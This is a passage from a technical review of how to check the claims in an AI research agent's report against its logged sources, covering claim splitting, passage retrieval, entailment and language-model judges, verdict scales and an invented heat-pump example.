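Other work also counts against splitting by default. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting each claim into two to four facts made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and cost two to four times as much. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that the verifiers it tested did not perform best on claims of the size FActScore produces, and trained a small model to choose a better size for each verifier. Today's models are much stronger than the ones in these experiments, so they may need even less splitting.

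These results do not transfer directly to a log check. Hu, Long and Wang wanted one verdict for a whole text, so they combined the scores of all its pieces, and a few bad pieces could spoil the result. They also ran a new search for every piece. A log check uses a fixed set of passages and has to show which part of a sentence is wrong. Because splitting helps locate the error, it can be worthwhile even if it does not make the verdicts more accurate.

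*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting claims into pieces improved results only when each piece came with its own matching evidence. When the verifier got the same evidence for every piece, splitting could make results worse. A sensible rule is to split a sentence only where its parts could receive different verdicts, and then to search the log for evidence on each part.

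### Sentences about many sources, or about none

No single study can support the claim "Most studies find that heat pumps lower energy bills." Unless the log includes a review with this finding, the checker has to split the claim into one for each study cited, then count how many are supported. Even a clear majority would only support a statement about the studies the agent read.

The checker should at least compare each sentence that summarises the report with the claims in the body, which already have verdicts. Many people read only the summary, and it can easily lose a "some" or a "may" that the body kept. Metropolitansky and Larson told their annotators that high-level introductions and conclusions usually contain no factual claim, and DEER leaves recaps (type D) unverified. Skipping these sentences avoids checking the same fact twice, but it can miss these changes in wording.

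"No study found that subsidies raise prices" could mean that researchers looked for the effect and didn't find it, or that the agent found no research on the question. The splitter has to work out which meaning is intended before anyone can check the claim.

Ordinary fact-checking has little use for sentences about the agent's search, and Metropolitansky and Larson's guidelines exclude sentences about what the search results did not contain. These sentences are worth keeping for a log check, because the log is the best evidence for them. The splitter can reword one as "The agent's searches returned no study that found subsidies raise prices", and the checker can test this against the queries and results. The stronger claim that no such study exists needs a passage that says so, perhaps from a literature review, because a search can miss studies that exist.

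### The heat-pump report, claim by claim

The four sentences of the invented report are short, and none needs splitting. The splitter only has to add the missing context, shown in brackets, and attach the citations.

| Claim to check | Citation | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1. [Heat-pump] sales [in the country] rose 30%. | Page A | Adding "from 2023 to 2024" because page A covers those years |
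| 2. Buyers [of heat pumps in the country] wait 12 weeks on average. | Page B | Dropping "on average", which is the part that page B contradicts |
| 3. The subsidy caused the rise [in heat-pump sales]. | Page A | Splitting it into "there was a subsidy" and "sales rose" |
| 4. The [subsidy] scheme began in April 2022. | None | Inheriting page A from sentence 3 |

The splitter should take context only from the user's question and the report. The mistake in the first row is easy to make because the claim lacks a time period, but taking the years from page A fits the claim to the evidence before the check has begun. If neither the question nor the report gives a period, the splitter should leave it open and note that it is missing.

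In sentence 4, "the scheme" refers to the subsidy in sentence 3, so a tracing step might also give sentence 4 the citation to page A. Sentence 3 identifies the scheme, but that is no reason to expect a page of sales figures to include its starting date. The claim is unsupported either way, but with the inherited citation, whoever repairs the report will be told that page A lacks the date rather than that the report never gave a source for it.

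## Finding the passages that could support each claim

A research run can log hundreds of documents, too many for a checker to compare with every claim. The checker first has to find the few passages that could support each claim. If the agent cites its passages as it writes, software only has to check those citations. Otherwise, the checker has to search the log after the agent has finished.

### Having the agent name its passages

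Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, trained a model to write down its evidence along with its answer. The model answers questions about images, using tools such as text recognition, web search and a calculator. For each sentence of the answer, it produces a record with three parts:

- the tool call that returned the evidence, such as "GoogleSearch_3"
- the source text, from the output of that call
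- the relation between the two, which is quotation (the sentence repeats the source), compression (it shortens the source) or inference (it combines, compares or calculates).

In a record for the claim "Sales rose 30%", the tool call would be the fetch of page A, the source text would contain the 2023 and 2024 sales figures, and the relation would be inference.

Another language model wrote the training examples. Its prompt required every source text to be an exact substring of the tool's output, so a simple string search can catch invented quotations. Yu and colleagues also removed the evidence behind each record and discarded the example if neither the answer nor the record changed, because the answer might not depend on that evidence. After this and other filters, they kept 14,183 of 23,655 examples.

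The model learned from these examples and then through reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts. The reward was

reward = a × t × (1 + 0.5u)

where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is 1 if every record passes the checks and 0 otherwise, and u is the share of tool calls that the records cite. A single bad pointer therefore reduces the reward for a correct answer to zero.

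On 2,550 test questions, the share of answers whose records all passed rose from 78% before reinforcement learning to 94% after it, and the share of correct answers rose from 74% to 78%. A model that had learned to use the tools but not to write records answered 71% correctly. With t removed from the reward, 92% of answers still had valid records, so this strict condition seems to explain little of the improvement.

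These results may not carry over to research reports. The answers in the dataset average 2.4 sentences, and each comes from about three tool calls. In the final test, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged the records, including whether the source text was authentic, which a string comparison could have settled.

Rewarding u could also backfire in research. It discourages tool calls that the answer doesn't cite, and the trained model made 3,486 calls, compared with 4,949 for the model without records. But a search that finds nothing is sometimes the only evidence for a claim such as "no regional figures exist". An agent with this reward might learn to skip such searches unless it can cite an empty result in its records.

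Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *FinVeriQA*, describe a simpler check in an assistant that answers questions about public companies. Code written in Python calculates the figures and stores them in notes with identifiers such as N1, while passages have identifiers such as P2. A small language model, Mistral-7B, writes an answer from this material. Software then accepts the draft d only if

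IDs(d) ⊆ IDs(N ∪ P) and Numbers(d) ⊆ Numbers(N)

where N is the set of notes and P the set of passages. In other words, every identifier in the draft must exist, and every number must appear in a note. If the draft fails, the model gets one more attempt. If that also fails, the software fills in a template from the notes.

This check would catch a made-up source or a figure from the model's memory. It would also reject a number that the model copies correctly from a passage if no note contains it. That works for an assistant whose figures all come from code. In a report with dates, prices and percentages from many web pages, a checker would have to accept numbers from the passages too.

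### When a valid pointer is wrong

Rajpurohit and colleagues asked the assistant two questions, one about NVIDIA's revenue and margins and one about the tone of Alphabet's annual report, and ran its answers through this check. Both answers passed at the first attempt, even though the assistant had read a sample file about AMD and presented its contents as information about NVIDIA and Alphabet. Every number matched a note, but the software never tested whether the note was about the right company. The first answer also left out margins, because the assistant's code calculates only changes in revenue. It still passed because the check doesn't compare the answer with the question.

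Both answers cited passage P2 for a sentence that P2 does not contain. The sentences matched the sixth and seventh passages in the file, which suggests that the prompt and the list of sources numbered the passages differently. The published prompts for TRACER also use inconsistent numbering. The number in "GoogleSearch_3" is a count of all tool calls in the run in the prompt for writing records, but a count of calls to the same tool in the prompt for verifying them. Software should assign each identifier once and store it in the log, so that the agent and the checker use the same one.

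Two answers can't show how common these failures are, but a larger experiment in the same paper examined a related weakness. Rajpurohit and colleagues took 60 questions about company filings and, in the relevant passage for each, raised or lowered one figure by 18% or 27%. Mistral-7B then answered from the altered passage. Looking for the answer's figure in the altered passage caught 35% of the wrong answers, and looking for it in the original caught 77%. The second result is an upper bound, because in practice a checker would not have a passage known to be correct.

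A log check would also pass many of these answers. That is correct if the agent received the altered text, because the check tests whether the text supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. But if a fetching tool or a summarising model changed the figure before it reached the agent, comparing the stored versions of the page can reveal the change.

Finally, a pointer is the model's own account of where a sentence came from. Yu and colleagues caution that a valid record doesn't prove that the model used the cited evidence for its answer. The model might have remembered the fact and then looked for a source to cite. One could test this by deleting page A and having the model write the sentence again. If it still wrote "30%", the figure could have come from memory or from another page. But this test would require a new run for each claim, and for a log check, whether the passage supports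 the claim matters more than where the claim came from.

### Why matching words is not enough

If the agent left no pointers, the simplest approach is to search the log for the report's own words. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, tried this on 54 runs of Chinese-language research tasks. They divided each agent's first saved draft and the material it had received into small units, then linked two units if they shared a web address or a string of at least 20 characters.

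String matching linked only 287 of 11,241 draft units, or 2.6%. With a minimum of 40 characters, the number fell to 57. Most of the matching strings were short proper names that occurred in several sources, so a match often failed to identify the source. Seven of the 54 runs had no matches.

One reason for this result is that the agents' instructions didn't ask for citations, and only six draft units contained a web address. Twenty characters can also hold a whole sentence in Chinese, which makes the rule stricter than it would be in English. Still, one would expect this result from agents that summarise and rephrase, because a draft can follow its sources closely without sharing a long string with any of them.

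Liu and colleagues also built graphs of how evidence moved through some of the runs. One graph covers eight runs and has 364 "anchors", the units counted in the final reports. Mechanical links, which need no judgement about meaning, connected none of these anchors to sources, because the graph had no type of mechanical link from sources to reports. The result therefore doesn't test word matching.

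Adding links that had been verified for meaning connected 125 anchors, or 34%. Only 44 anchors had a link for explicit use of evidence. The other semantic links covered relations such as a draft passage carried forward into a later version, which does not identify the passage's source. An anchor without a link could still have support in the log, so these figures are not rates of unsupported claims.

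Exact matching is more useful for quotations, names, dates and figures, but it can fail for trivial reasons. Liu and colleagues split documents only at blank lines in an early version of one measurement, and 4,845 of 13,173 extracted spans failed a verbatim check. In another case, a model had to quote a web address and wrote the Chinese title in readable characters. The stored address had it in percent-encoding, which replaces such characters with codes, so the strings didn't match. A checker should at least convert both texts to the same encoding, spacing and style of quotation marks before comparing them.

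A model can also point to text without copying it. Liu and colleagues number the paragraphs of drafts and reports, have the model return only the numbers, and use software to retrieve the text. VeriTrail does something similar with sentence identifiers. This removes copying errors, but the model can still choose the wrong passage.

### Searching the log by meaning

Zhan and colleagues search by meaning in DeepHalluBench. For each claim, their checker narrows down the documents in four steps:

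1. It cuts each document into chunks of 15 sentences.
2. An embedding model, bge-m3, turns the claim and each chunk into a list of numbers that represents the meaning. The checker compares the lists and drops every chunk whose similarity to the claim is below 0.4.
3. A second model, bge-reranker-v2-m3, ranks the remaining chunks by how relevant they are to the claim.
4. The checker keeps the top five chunks for the judging step, in which a small entailment model settles the clear cases and a larger model decides the rest.

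The judge therefore receives at most 75 sentences per claim, however many documents the agent read. If the supporting sentence is not among them, the checker may mark a supported claim as unsupported, which is called a false flag. A better judge can't fix this, because it wouldn't receive that sentence either.

Zhan and colleagues chose the cutoff by testing several values on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia. The final verdicts were most accurate at 0.4, with 95.2% correct. Accuracy was 94.3% at 0.3, 91.9% at 0.5, 86.4% at 0.6 and 80.3% at 0.7.

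A high cutoff does much more damage than a low one. A cutoff of 0.3 lets through a few more irrelevant chunks, which the reranker can still push down the list, but a cutoff of 0.7 discards chunks that the judge needs. Nearly all the damage falls on supported claims, because an unsupported claim still gets the right verdict when the search returns nothing. The drop in accuracy therefore probably understates how much evidence is lost at 0.7.

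They chose the chunk length in a similar way, trying every length from 1 to 20 sentences on part of FEVER. Chunks of fewer than five sentences did worse, probably because they separated statements from their context. Accuracy was highest at 15 sentences and dipped slightly beyond that. They used five chunks throughout.

The whole procedure reached 87.3% on scientific claims from another dataset, SciFact-Open. Neither dataset shows the search's recall on a research agent's log, meaning the share of supporting passages it finds there. Zhan and colleagues point out that recall on real trajectories cannot be measured directly, because there is generally no record of which passages support which claims, so they use the benchmark results as a substitute. But Wikipedia articles are cleaner than the text a fetching tool returns, which may include part of a menu, a cookie notice and a table without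 line breaks.

Rajpurohit and colleagues tested four ways of finding passages in company filings, using 50 questions. A keyword search put a correct passage among its top five results for 74% of the questions. An embedding search, a combination of the two, and that combination with a reranker each did so for 76%. Each method therefore failed on about a quarter of the questions, even though it searched only the relevant section of the right company's latest filing. Finding evidence for a finished claim may be easier, since a claim usually contains more of the words to look for than a question does.

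Some failures happen before the search begins. In the same project, the first version of the software that extracted sections from filings returned 40 characters for NVIDIA's risk factors because it had found the heading in the table of contents. The corrected version returned 114,916 characters. A log with the shorter text would make any claim about those risks look unsupported, and no choice of cutoff or reranker could fix that.

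A checker can avoid some of these errors by searching less. FinVeriQA passes a whole section to the model if the section fits within 12,000 tokens (roughly 9,000 English words). The same approach suits a claim that cites one page, because current models can read an entire web page at once. Searching by meaning is then necessary only for very long documents, claims without a citation, and claims that the cited page doesn't support. In these cases, combining embeddings with a keyword search is sensible, because two passages may have similar embeddings even if their dates or figures differ.

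Some systems run a search of this kind before the user sees the report. Anthropic's 2025 account of its research system describes a separate citation agent, which goes through the report and the documents to find where citations belong. This gives the writing agent one less task, but the citations don't record what the writing agent relied on. A checker should test them as it would the suggestions of any other search. If the citation agent and the checker use the same search method, they may miss the same passages.

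### Calculations, comparisons, tables and translations

**Calculated figures** often appear nowhere in the log. Page A never mentions 30%, so a search for that number finds nothing. The checker has to look for the inputs, which are sales of 40,000 and 52,000, and do the calculation itself:

(52,000 − 40,000) / 40,000 = 0.30

It also has to choose the right base. Dividing the same difference by 52,000 gives 23%, a common mistake in reports.

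Code should do the arithmetic. In tests by Rajpurohit and colleagues, Mistral-7B got only 29 of 100 financial calculations right and reported a 9.44% fall as a 6.83% rise. GPT-5 got 49 of 50 right with minimal reasoning. Current models are better still, but code is exact and needs almost no compute. The checker also needs a tolerance for rounding. Rajpurohit and colleagues accepted answers within 0.1 or within 1% of the exact value.

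The best solution is for the agent to record each calculation when it makes it. A typical note in FinVeriQA gives revenue of $7.10 billion, up 7.6% from $6.60 billion in the previous quarter. With such a note, the checker can look for the two revenue figures and repeat the calculation. Both figures still have to come from a passage, because the note itself is not evidence for them.

Comparisons may need several passages to support them. Suppose the claim is that heat-pump sales grew faster in Norway than in Sweden, and the log has one page on each country. Neither page supports the claim alone. Zhan and colleagues count a claim as supported if at least one document in the evidence scope supports it, so their checker could flag this one even though the agent had all the evidence. Splitting the claim into one growth rate per country doesn't help much, because neither new claim compares the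 two countries.

For a claim about both Norway and Sweden, the checker should search for each country separately and give the judge the results together, because a single search might return five chunks about Norway and none about Sweden. TRACER's format allows several records per sentence, which suits claims that need more than one passage. But its dataset averages only 1.07 records per sentence, so its results are weak evidence of how well models can point to several passages at once.

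**Tables** are hard to divide into chunks of 15 sentences because they aren't written in sentences. Depending on how the software splits the text, it may count a whole table as one sentence or put a row in a different chunk from its column headings. A row that reads "Heat pumps 40,000 52,000" is little use to a judge without the years above it. The judge may also need the unit from a caption and an important exclusion from a footnote.

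FinVeriQA leaves tables out of its passage search and is designed to take reported figures from a structured database instead. Few web pages come with such a database, so a checker that dropped their tables would call many correct figures unsupported. It is better to store each row with its column headings, the caption, the unit and any footnotes. Even then, a weak model can have difficulty reading the right cell. In the experiment with altered figures, Mistral-7B gave the right figure only half the time when the passage was unaltered. Rajpurohit and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to extract figures from raw tabular text.

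**Translated sources** make most exact matching fail. If page A were in German and the report in English, they might share only names and numbers, and even the numbers could look different, since German writes 52,000 as 52.000. A multilingual embedding model such as bge-m3 can still find the passage, but the cutoff of 0.4 comes from English claims and text. Similarity scores may well be lower across languages, so anyone checking a multilingual run should test the cutoff again.

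The log should keep the original text alongside any translation the agent read. If a translation tool turned "up to 12 weeks" into "12 weeks", a claim based on the translation would pass a check against the translated text but fail one against the original. Together, the two results would show that the agent accurately reported what it read and that the error came from the tool.

### How much of the log to search

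The evidence scope affects which passages the checker finds and what its verdict means. Searching only the documents that a claim cites tests whether they support it. This matters most to readers, who will look for the evidence there. Searching everything the agent received tests whether the agent had any grounds for the claim, which is more useful for repairing the report or improving the agent.

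With the narrow scope, a wrong citation looks the same as missing evidence. The wide scope can match a claim with a passage about something else, because a log of hundreds of documents contains many similar statements. For example, a page on heat pumps in another country might also mention waits of 12 weeks. The proper names that Liu and colleagues found in several sources are a mild case of this problem, and FinVeriQA's AMD figures are a serious one. To limit these mistakes, the search should use the full claim with its country, company and period, and the judge's input should include each page's title and date as well as the chunk.

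It is therefore best to search the cited documents first, as Zhan and colleagues do for the final report, and to search the whole log only for claims that fail or have no citation. For claims in the agent's intermediate summaries, which often lack citations, they search the whole log from the start. If an intermediate claim still fails, they compare it with the ten most similar earlier claims that passed, and a language model may accept it as a reasonable inference or as common knowledge. This avoids flagging every incidental remark, but it is too lenient for a final report, where a claim should have support in the logged passages.

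Even the wide scope excludes the agent's own notes and any page it opened only after writing the sentence. The checker can still use the notes to find a passage, and the later pages may help repair a citation. Search snippets belong in the scope, but the checker should label them, since a few words without context are weaker evidence than a page. Facts from the user's prompt also need their own label, because the agent may repeat them but did not find them.

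The table applies this to the invented heat-pump report. For each claim, it compares the results of an exact search for the key words with the closest passage in the whole log.

| Claim | Exact search | Closest passage | Scope needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sales rose 30%. | "30%" occurs nowhere. | Page A: sales of 40,000 in 2023 and 52,000 in 2024 | Cited page |
| 2. Buyers wait 12 weeks on average. | "12 weeks" occurs on page B. | Page B: some installers report waits of up to 12 weeks | Cited page |
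| 3. The subsidy caused the rise. | "Subsidy" occurs in the snippet for page C. | Snippet for page C: the subsidy drove the rise in sales | Whole log, because the citation is to page A |
| 4. The scheme began in April 2022. | "April 2022" occurs nowhere. | Snippet for page C, which mentions the subsidy but no date | Whole log, because there is no citation |

Exact search finds nothing for claim 1, although page A contains the figures behind it. It also finds a perfect match for claim 2, although page B doesn't give an average. Searching by meaning finds the right passage for both claims, but it also returns one for claim 4 because the snippet is about the same subsidy. The judge must therefore be able to reject every passage it receives.

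## Judging whether a passage supports a claim

The search returns passages about the right subject, and a judge then decides whether any of them establishes the claim. The judge is an entailment model, a language model with written instructions, or one followed by the other.

### What each judge sees

An entailment model takes two texts, a passage and a claim, and estimates how likely it is that the passage implies the claim, contradicts it or does neither. It is fast, uses little compute and always gives the same pair of texts the same score. But it takes no other input, so it can't follow instructions, such as a rule about rounding, and it doesn't explain its score.

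A language model can use instructions and more context, and checkers vary in how much they give it. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), a public evaluation of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, GPT-4o received one sentence and the passage that sentence cited, and returned a label with no explanation. The judge in DeepHalluBench, DeepSeek-V3.2, received the claim, the user's query and a chunk of a document. It reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, a one-sentence explanation and a confidence score. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), Leung, Lumer and colleagues gave their judges the text of the cited page.

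In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models answer clinical questions and back each sentence with exact quotes from medical guidelines. Their judge sees the question, the sentence and its quotes. It may use the question to work out which patient the sentence is about, but never as evidence. It has to write its reasoning and copy out the words that support the claim before it chooses a verdict. Software can then confirm that the copied words occur in the passage.

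A judge that sees only short extracts, such as the 150 characters that Anthropic returns with a citation, will flag many sound claims. Quotes fully supported only 37% of Claude Opus 5's claims in this test. Zhang and colleagues then had a language model look for the missing evidence in the guideline sections that Opus had read, which raised the figure to 85%. Software checked that the new quotes were genuine, but the model itself judged whether they were sufficient, so 85% may be a little high.

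### Two, three or four verdicts

The simplest scale has two verdicts, supported and unsupported, which are enough to calculate an error rate. Zhan and colleagues use this scale in DeepHalluBench. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, also uses two verdicts, but acknowledges that lawyers consider other factors, including whether a later decision overruled the one cited.

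Scales with three verdicts can measure different things. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes an evaluation of how much of a sentence has support, with full support scored as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies claims in research reports as supported, contradicted or insufficiently evidenced.

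The "partial" label is most useful when sentences haven't been split into separate claims. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the claim is that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the quote gives the dose and not the 12 weeks. Splitting the sentence would produce one supported claim and one unsupported claim, so the label is less necessary in a log check.

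Some scales add a fourth verdict to full, partial and no support. Zhang and colleagues add "contradicted", while *GANDR* (2026), which audits claims in legal answers, adds "miscited".

A checker with only two verdicts merges "contradicted" and "not mentioned". Zhan and colleagues did this when they tested their judge on FEVER, citing earlier work that found the distinction highly subjective. The heat-pump report shows why people might disagree about which verdict applies. On page B, some installers report waits of up to 12 weeks, and the report gives 12 weeks as the average. If 12 weeks is the longest wait, the average must be lower unless every buyer waits that long, so the page seems to contradict the claim. But other installers might have longer waits, in which case the page doesn't mention the average.

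Grouping claims the page contradicts with claims it doesn't mention hides which fix each one needs. If a page shows sales falling and the report says they rose, the agent misread its source and someone should correct the sentence. If the page doesn't mention sales, the claim may well be true, and another search could find a source for it. A checker can record the verdict as "unsupported" in both cases and give "contradicted" or "not mentioned" as the reason. Disagreements about the reason then don't change the error rate.

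Contradictions may be rare when the model has the source text. The main judge in Zhang and colleagues' study found only 2 contradictions among 7,049 claims with genuine quotes. But those claims came from short answers in which the models chose their own quotes. A research agent that merges dozens of pages has many more chances to contradict a source.

### When passages disagree

One passage can also support a claim while another conflicts with it. DeepHalluBench's verdicts don't show such conflicts, because a claim counts as supported if one document supports it.

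Adding a verdict for conflicting evidence helps less than one might hope. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested judges that could choose between "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" and "not enough information". One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but qualified it for lung patients who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models chose "refutes" rather than "conflicting", with an average confidence of 0.96.

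On 150 claims labeled "conflicting" in the dataset, four individual judges picked a side between 21% and 48% of the time. The prompt included a detailed description of that label, an instruction not to pick a side in such cases, and three examples. Xu did not complete an independent review of the labels, so some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings of the evidence.

Asking about the conflict separately worked better. When Xu asked in a fresh conversation whether the evidence was two-sided, two of the judges recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had wrongly picked a side, and reported one in under 12% of the cases where picking a side had been correct. A checker could therefore look for support first, then ask in a separate call whether any other passage contradicts the claim. More searching may help when evidence is missing, but not when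 the report ignored half of the evidence it already had.

### An entailment model followed by a language model

DeepHalluBench uses both kinds of judge to save money. For each claim, the checker starts with the five chunks that the search selected:

1. The entailment model estimates whether the chunks imply the claim.
2. If it predicts entailment with a score above 0.99, the claim is supported and the check ends.
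3. If the score is lower, or the model predicts anything else, the language model decides.

The entailment model can therefore accept a claim but never reject one. Its only mistakes at this stage are accepting unsupported claims, and no later step reviews the claims it accepts.

Zhan and colleagues tested the parts separately on 659 claims from FEVER and 279 from SciFact-Open. The table shows how often each judge was right and, for the entailment model, how many claims fell in each band of scores.

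| Judge | FEVER | SciFact-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, score 0.99 to 1.00 | 98.47% (261 claims) | 90.09% (111 claims) |
| Entailment model, score 0.95 to 0.99 | 86.02% (93 claims) | 71.43% (42 claims) |
| Entailment model, score 0.90 to 0.95 | 68.00% (25 claims) | 84.62% (13 claims) |
| Language model alone | 93.33% | 85.87% |
| Both in sequence | 94.02% | 86.23% |

The results support a strict cutoff, because the entailment model was wrong on about one in seven FEVER claims even in the band that includes a score of 0.97. The lowest band has too few claims for its exact figures to be reliable, which probably explains why accuracy on SciFact-Open seems to recover there.

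The entailment model settled about 40% of the claims in each dataset. Using both judges was slightly more accurate than using the language model alone, but only by about five claims on FEVER and one on SciFact-Open. It is safer to conclude that running the entailment model first does not reduce accuracy on these datasets than that it improves accuracy.

Results on FEVER probably overstate the entailment model's accuracy, since its full name lists FEVER among its training datasets. SciFact-Open looks like a fairer test, and there the model was wrong on 11 of the 111 claims it settled. The language model would have made about as many mistakes on those claims, since replacing its verdicts with the entailment model's changed the total number of mistakes by only one. But the language model would also have explained each verdict, and someone could review those explanations.

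The trajectories that Zhan and colleagues audited by hand had about 286 claims each, so the first step would avoid language-model calls for roughly 115 claims per run. This saving matters in a benchmark with hundreds of runs, but for a single report it is simpler to send every claim to the language model.

### A second round for claims that fail

DeepHalluBench checks failed claims a second time. For a cited claim in the final report, the second check searches everything the agent retrieved, to distinguish claims that cite the wrong source from claims that no retrieved source supports.

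Claims from intermediate summaries are checked differently because many are the agent's reflections on its own work, such as "Reviewing the bibliography will help uncover the poet's identity". No web page will confirm that, so the checker looks at similar claims that have already passed. The language model also sees relevant earlier actions, and it accepts a reflection that follows from this material or is a reasonable hypothesis or next step. The prompt includes an example the model should reject, in which the agent states that a blogger organised a summer workshop after its searches found no evidence that the blogger hosted events.

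Mistakes can accumulate in this design. If the judge wrongly accepts an early claim, that claim joins the list of supported ones and can help justify later claims. The final report is better protected because the checker compares its cited claims only with documents.

### Which way doubtful cases go

Zhan and colleagues instruct their judge to treat ambiguous cases as supported. For instance, their prompt instructs it to accept conclusions that "naturally follow" from a chunk unless the chunk clearly contradicts them. This makes the total rate of unsupported and misattributed claims too low, so the judge is unlikely to make an agent look less reliable than it is. Failing to find supporting evidence during the search raises the rate.

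The bias in the number of misattributed claims alone is harder to predict. If the first round is lenient, some claims with wrong citations pass, which lowers the number. If the second round is lenient, some unsupported claims are counted as misattributed because of weak evidence elsewhere in the log, which raises it.

Zhang and colleagues do the reverse. When a case falls between two verdicts, their judge must choose the one that gives the claim less credit, which makes the rate of full support too low. The two checkers' rates would therefore not be comparable even if they covered the same subject.

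The verdicts also depend on which model is the judge. Zhang and colleagues ran the same prompt on the same 7,049 claims with three models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rated 55% of the claims fully supported, GPT-5-mini 53% and Grok 4.3 only 43%.

Judges can also be strict without any such instruction. Leung and colleagues tested eight models as judges on 624 pairs of a claim and a cited page, all from one long report on 25 topics. They had planted errors in about 60% of the claims, for example by describing a Taylor series as a finite sum when the cited textbook has an infinite one. The judges rejected between 18% (GPT-5.4-mini) and 47% (GPT-OSS-120B) of the citations that did support their claims. These rates are rough because only about 115 pairs had a supporting citation.

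The same judges rejected at least 86% of the claims with even the subtlest planted errors, and nearly all of those that stated the opposite of the truth. These rates may overstate how well the judges detect errors, because many of the cited pages apparently didn't support even the original claim. About 40% of the claims had no planted error, but only 18% of all pairs passed according to the reference labels. When a page didn't support the original claim, a judge could reject the altered version without noticing the planted error.

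If a report is about to be published, the judge should flag any claim that the passage doesn't clearly support, because a false flag does less harm than a missed error. When comparing agents, using the same rule and the same judge for all of them matters more than how the rule treats doubtful claims.

### Stronger wording and wider scope

Most claims that a passage doesn't fully support aren't simply false. To classify them, Zhang and colleagues first check whether the passage makes the point at all. If it doesn't, the claim adds something that isn't in the passage. If the passage makes a weaker version of the point, the claim overstates it by using stronger wording, covering more people or turning an association into a cause.

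Their judge found 3,145 claims with less than full support. It classified 87% of them as additions, 9% as stronger wording and 4% as wider scope, and found only 12 cases where a claim presented an association as a cause. But overstatement may be more common than this, since judges often miss it.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small edits that pushed claims further beyond their evidence. Three annotators confirmed the direction of each edit. Seven language models then graded how far the claims overreached, and the table shows how often an edit changed a model's verdict.

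| Edit | Verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Removing a hedge such as "may" | 21% |
| Adding an intensifier such as "substantially" | 24% |
| Widening the population | 30% |
| Presenting one observation as a general fact | 36% |
| Removing a condition | 38% |
| Extending the claim to another field | 45% |
| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "most" | 45% |

Harmless edits, such as reordering a sentence, changed the verdict about 5% of the time, so the judges did respond to overstatement, but not often. They were worst at detecting that a claim had become more certain. The best of the seven, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56% of the edits, and the worst detected only 9%. Most of the judges were small or cheap models, and today's strongest models may do better. Grading overreach is also a slightly different task from judging support.

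These results are a good reason to ask the judge explicitly about wording. The judge could list the hedges, conditions and quantifiers in the passage and in the claim, then compare the lists. If asked only whether the passage supports the claim, it can easily pass a claim that has the right subject and numbers but has lost a "may".

Some strengthening is harmless. Zhan and colleagues' prompt allows "highly effective" as a description of a vaccine with efficacy above 90%, and most readers would agree. A reasonable test is whether someone who relied on the claim would act differently after reading the passage.

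### Other borderline cases

**Correlation and cause.** A page reporting that sales were higher in regions with a subsidy doesn't support the claim that the subsidy raised sales. If the page itself names the subsidy as the cause, it supports the claim, even if its reasoning is weak. The judge also shouldn't infer a cause from a sequence of events, such as "Sales rose after the subsidy began."

An entailment model could easily miss the difference between "up to 12 weeks" and "12 weeks on average", because the claim and the passage share most of their words. If it scored the claim above 0.99, the claim would pass without being sent to the language model. It would make sense to send every claim with a number to the language model, whatever the score. Zhang and colleagues' judge already marks claims that depend on a number, dose, threshold or date, but only after processing them.

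**Arithmetic.** The judge's instructions need to allow for calculated figures such as the 30%. Zhang and colleagues' prompt requires the passage to "explicitly" support every point, and a judge following that rule could reject correct calculations.

The verdict should record when the only evidence is a snippet. Claims about what the agent did need particular care. Under Zhan and colleagues' prompt, the checker accepts "The agent has successfully accessed the product page" if it has text from that page. The snippet for page C might then count as proof that the agent opened page C, even though the fetch failed. The log's entry for the fetch is much better evidence of whether the agent opened the page.

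**Common knowledge.** A report doesn't need a source for the statement that heat pumps run on electricity. But a judge that accepts claims based on outside knowledge will also accept facts that the agent recalled from memory, which a log check should find. Zhang and colleagues forbid their judge to use outside knowledge. A checker can follow the same rule and give the few obvious claims a separate label, such as "no source needed", so that they count as neither supported nor unsupported.

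**Claims of absence.** *GANDR* leaves open how a verdict scale should handle a claim that something does not exist, because there may be nothing to cite for it. If the splitter has reworded the claim to be about the agent's searches, the judge needs the search queries and results instead of a passage.

### Verdicts for the heat-pump report

The table gives the results of both rounds for each claim in the invented report. Claim 4 has no citation, so from the start the checker compares it with the whole log.

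| Claim | Cited page | Whole log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sales rose 30%. | Page A gives 40,000 and 52,000, an increase of 30%. | Not needed | Supported, by calculation |
| 2. Buyers wait 12 weeks on average. | Page B gives 12 weeks as the upper limit that some installers report. | No other passage about waiting times | Unsupported; page B appears to contradict it |
| 3. The subsidy caused the rise. | Page A has no information about the cause. | The snippet for page C names the subsidy as what drove the rise. | Misattributed; the only evidence is a snippet |
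| 4. The scheme began in April 2022. | None | The snippet mentions the subsidy but no date. | Unsupported; not mentioned |

Claim 1 passes with a reservation, because it doesn't give a period and the calculation holds only for the change from 2023 to 2024. If the user had asked about the past five years, a reader would take the 30% to cover all five, which page A would not support.

Claim 3 passes the second round only because the snippet contains the causal claim. If the snippet had reported only that sales rose in the year the subsidy began, claim 3 would be unsupported, and moving the citation to page C would not fix it.

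## Following a claim back through notes and summaries

The judge found claim 2 of the heat-pump report, that buyers wait 12 weeks on average, to be unsupported. That verdict doesn't show where "on average" came from. If a single agent read page B and wrote the report, there is only one place to look. But suppose the run had used several agents, which produced this invented chain of texts:

1. Page B: Some installers report waits of up to 12 weeks.
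2. A reader agent's note: Installers report waits of up to 12 weeks.
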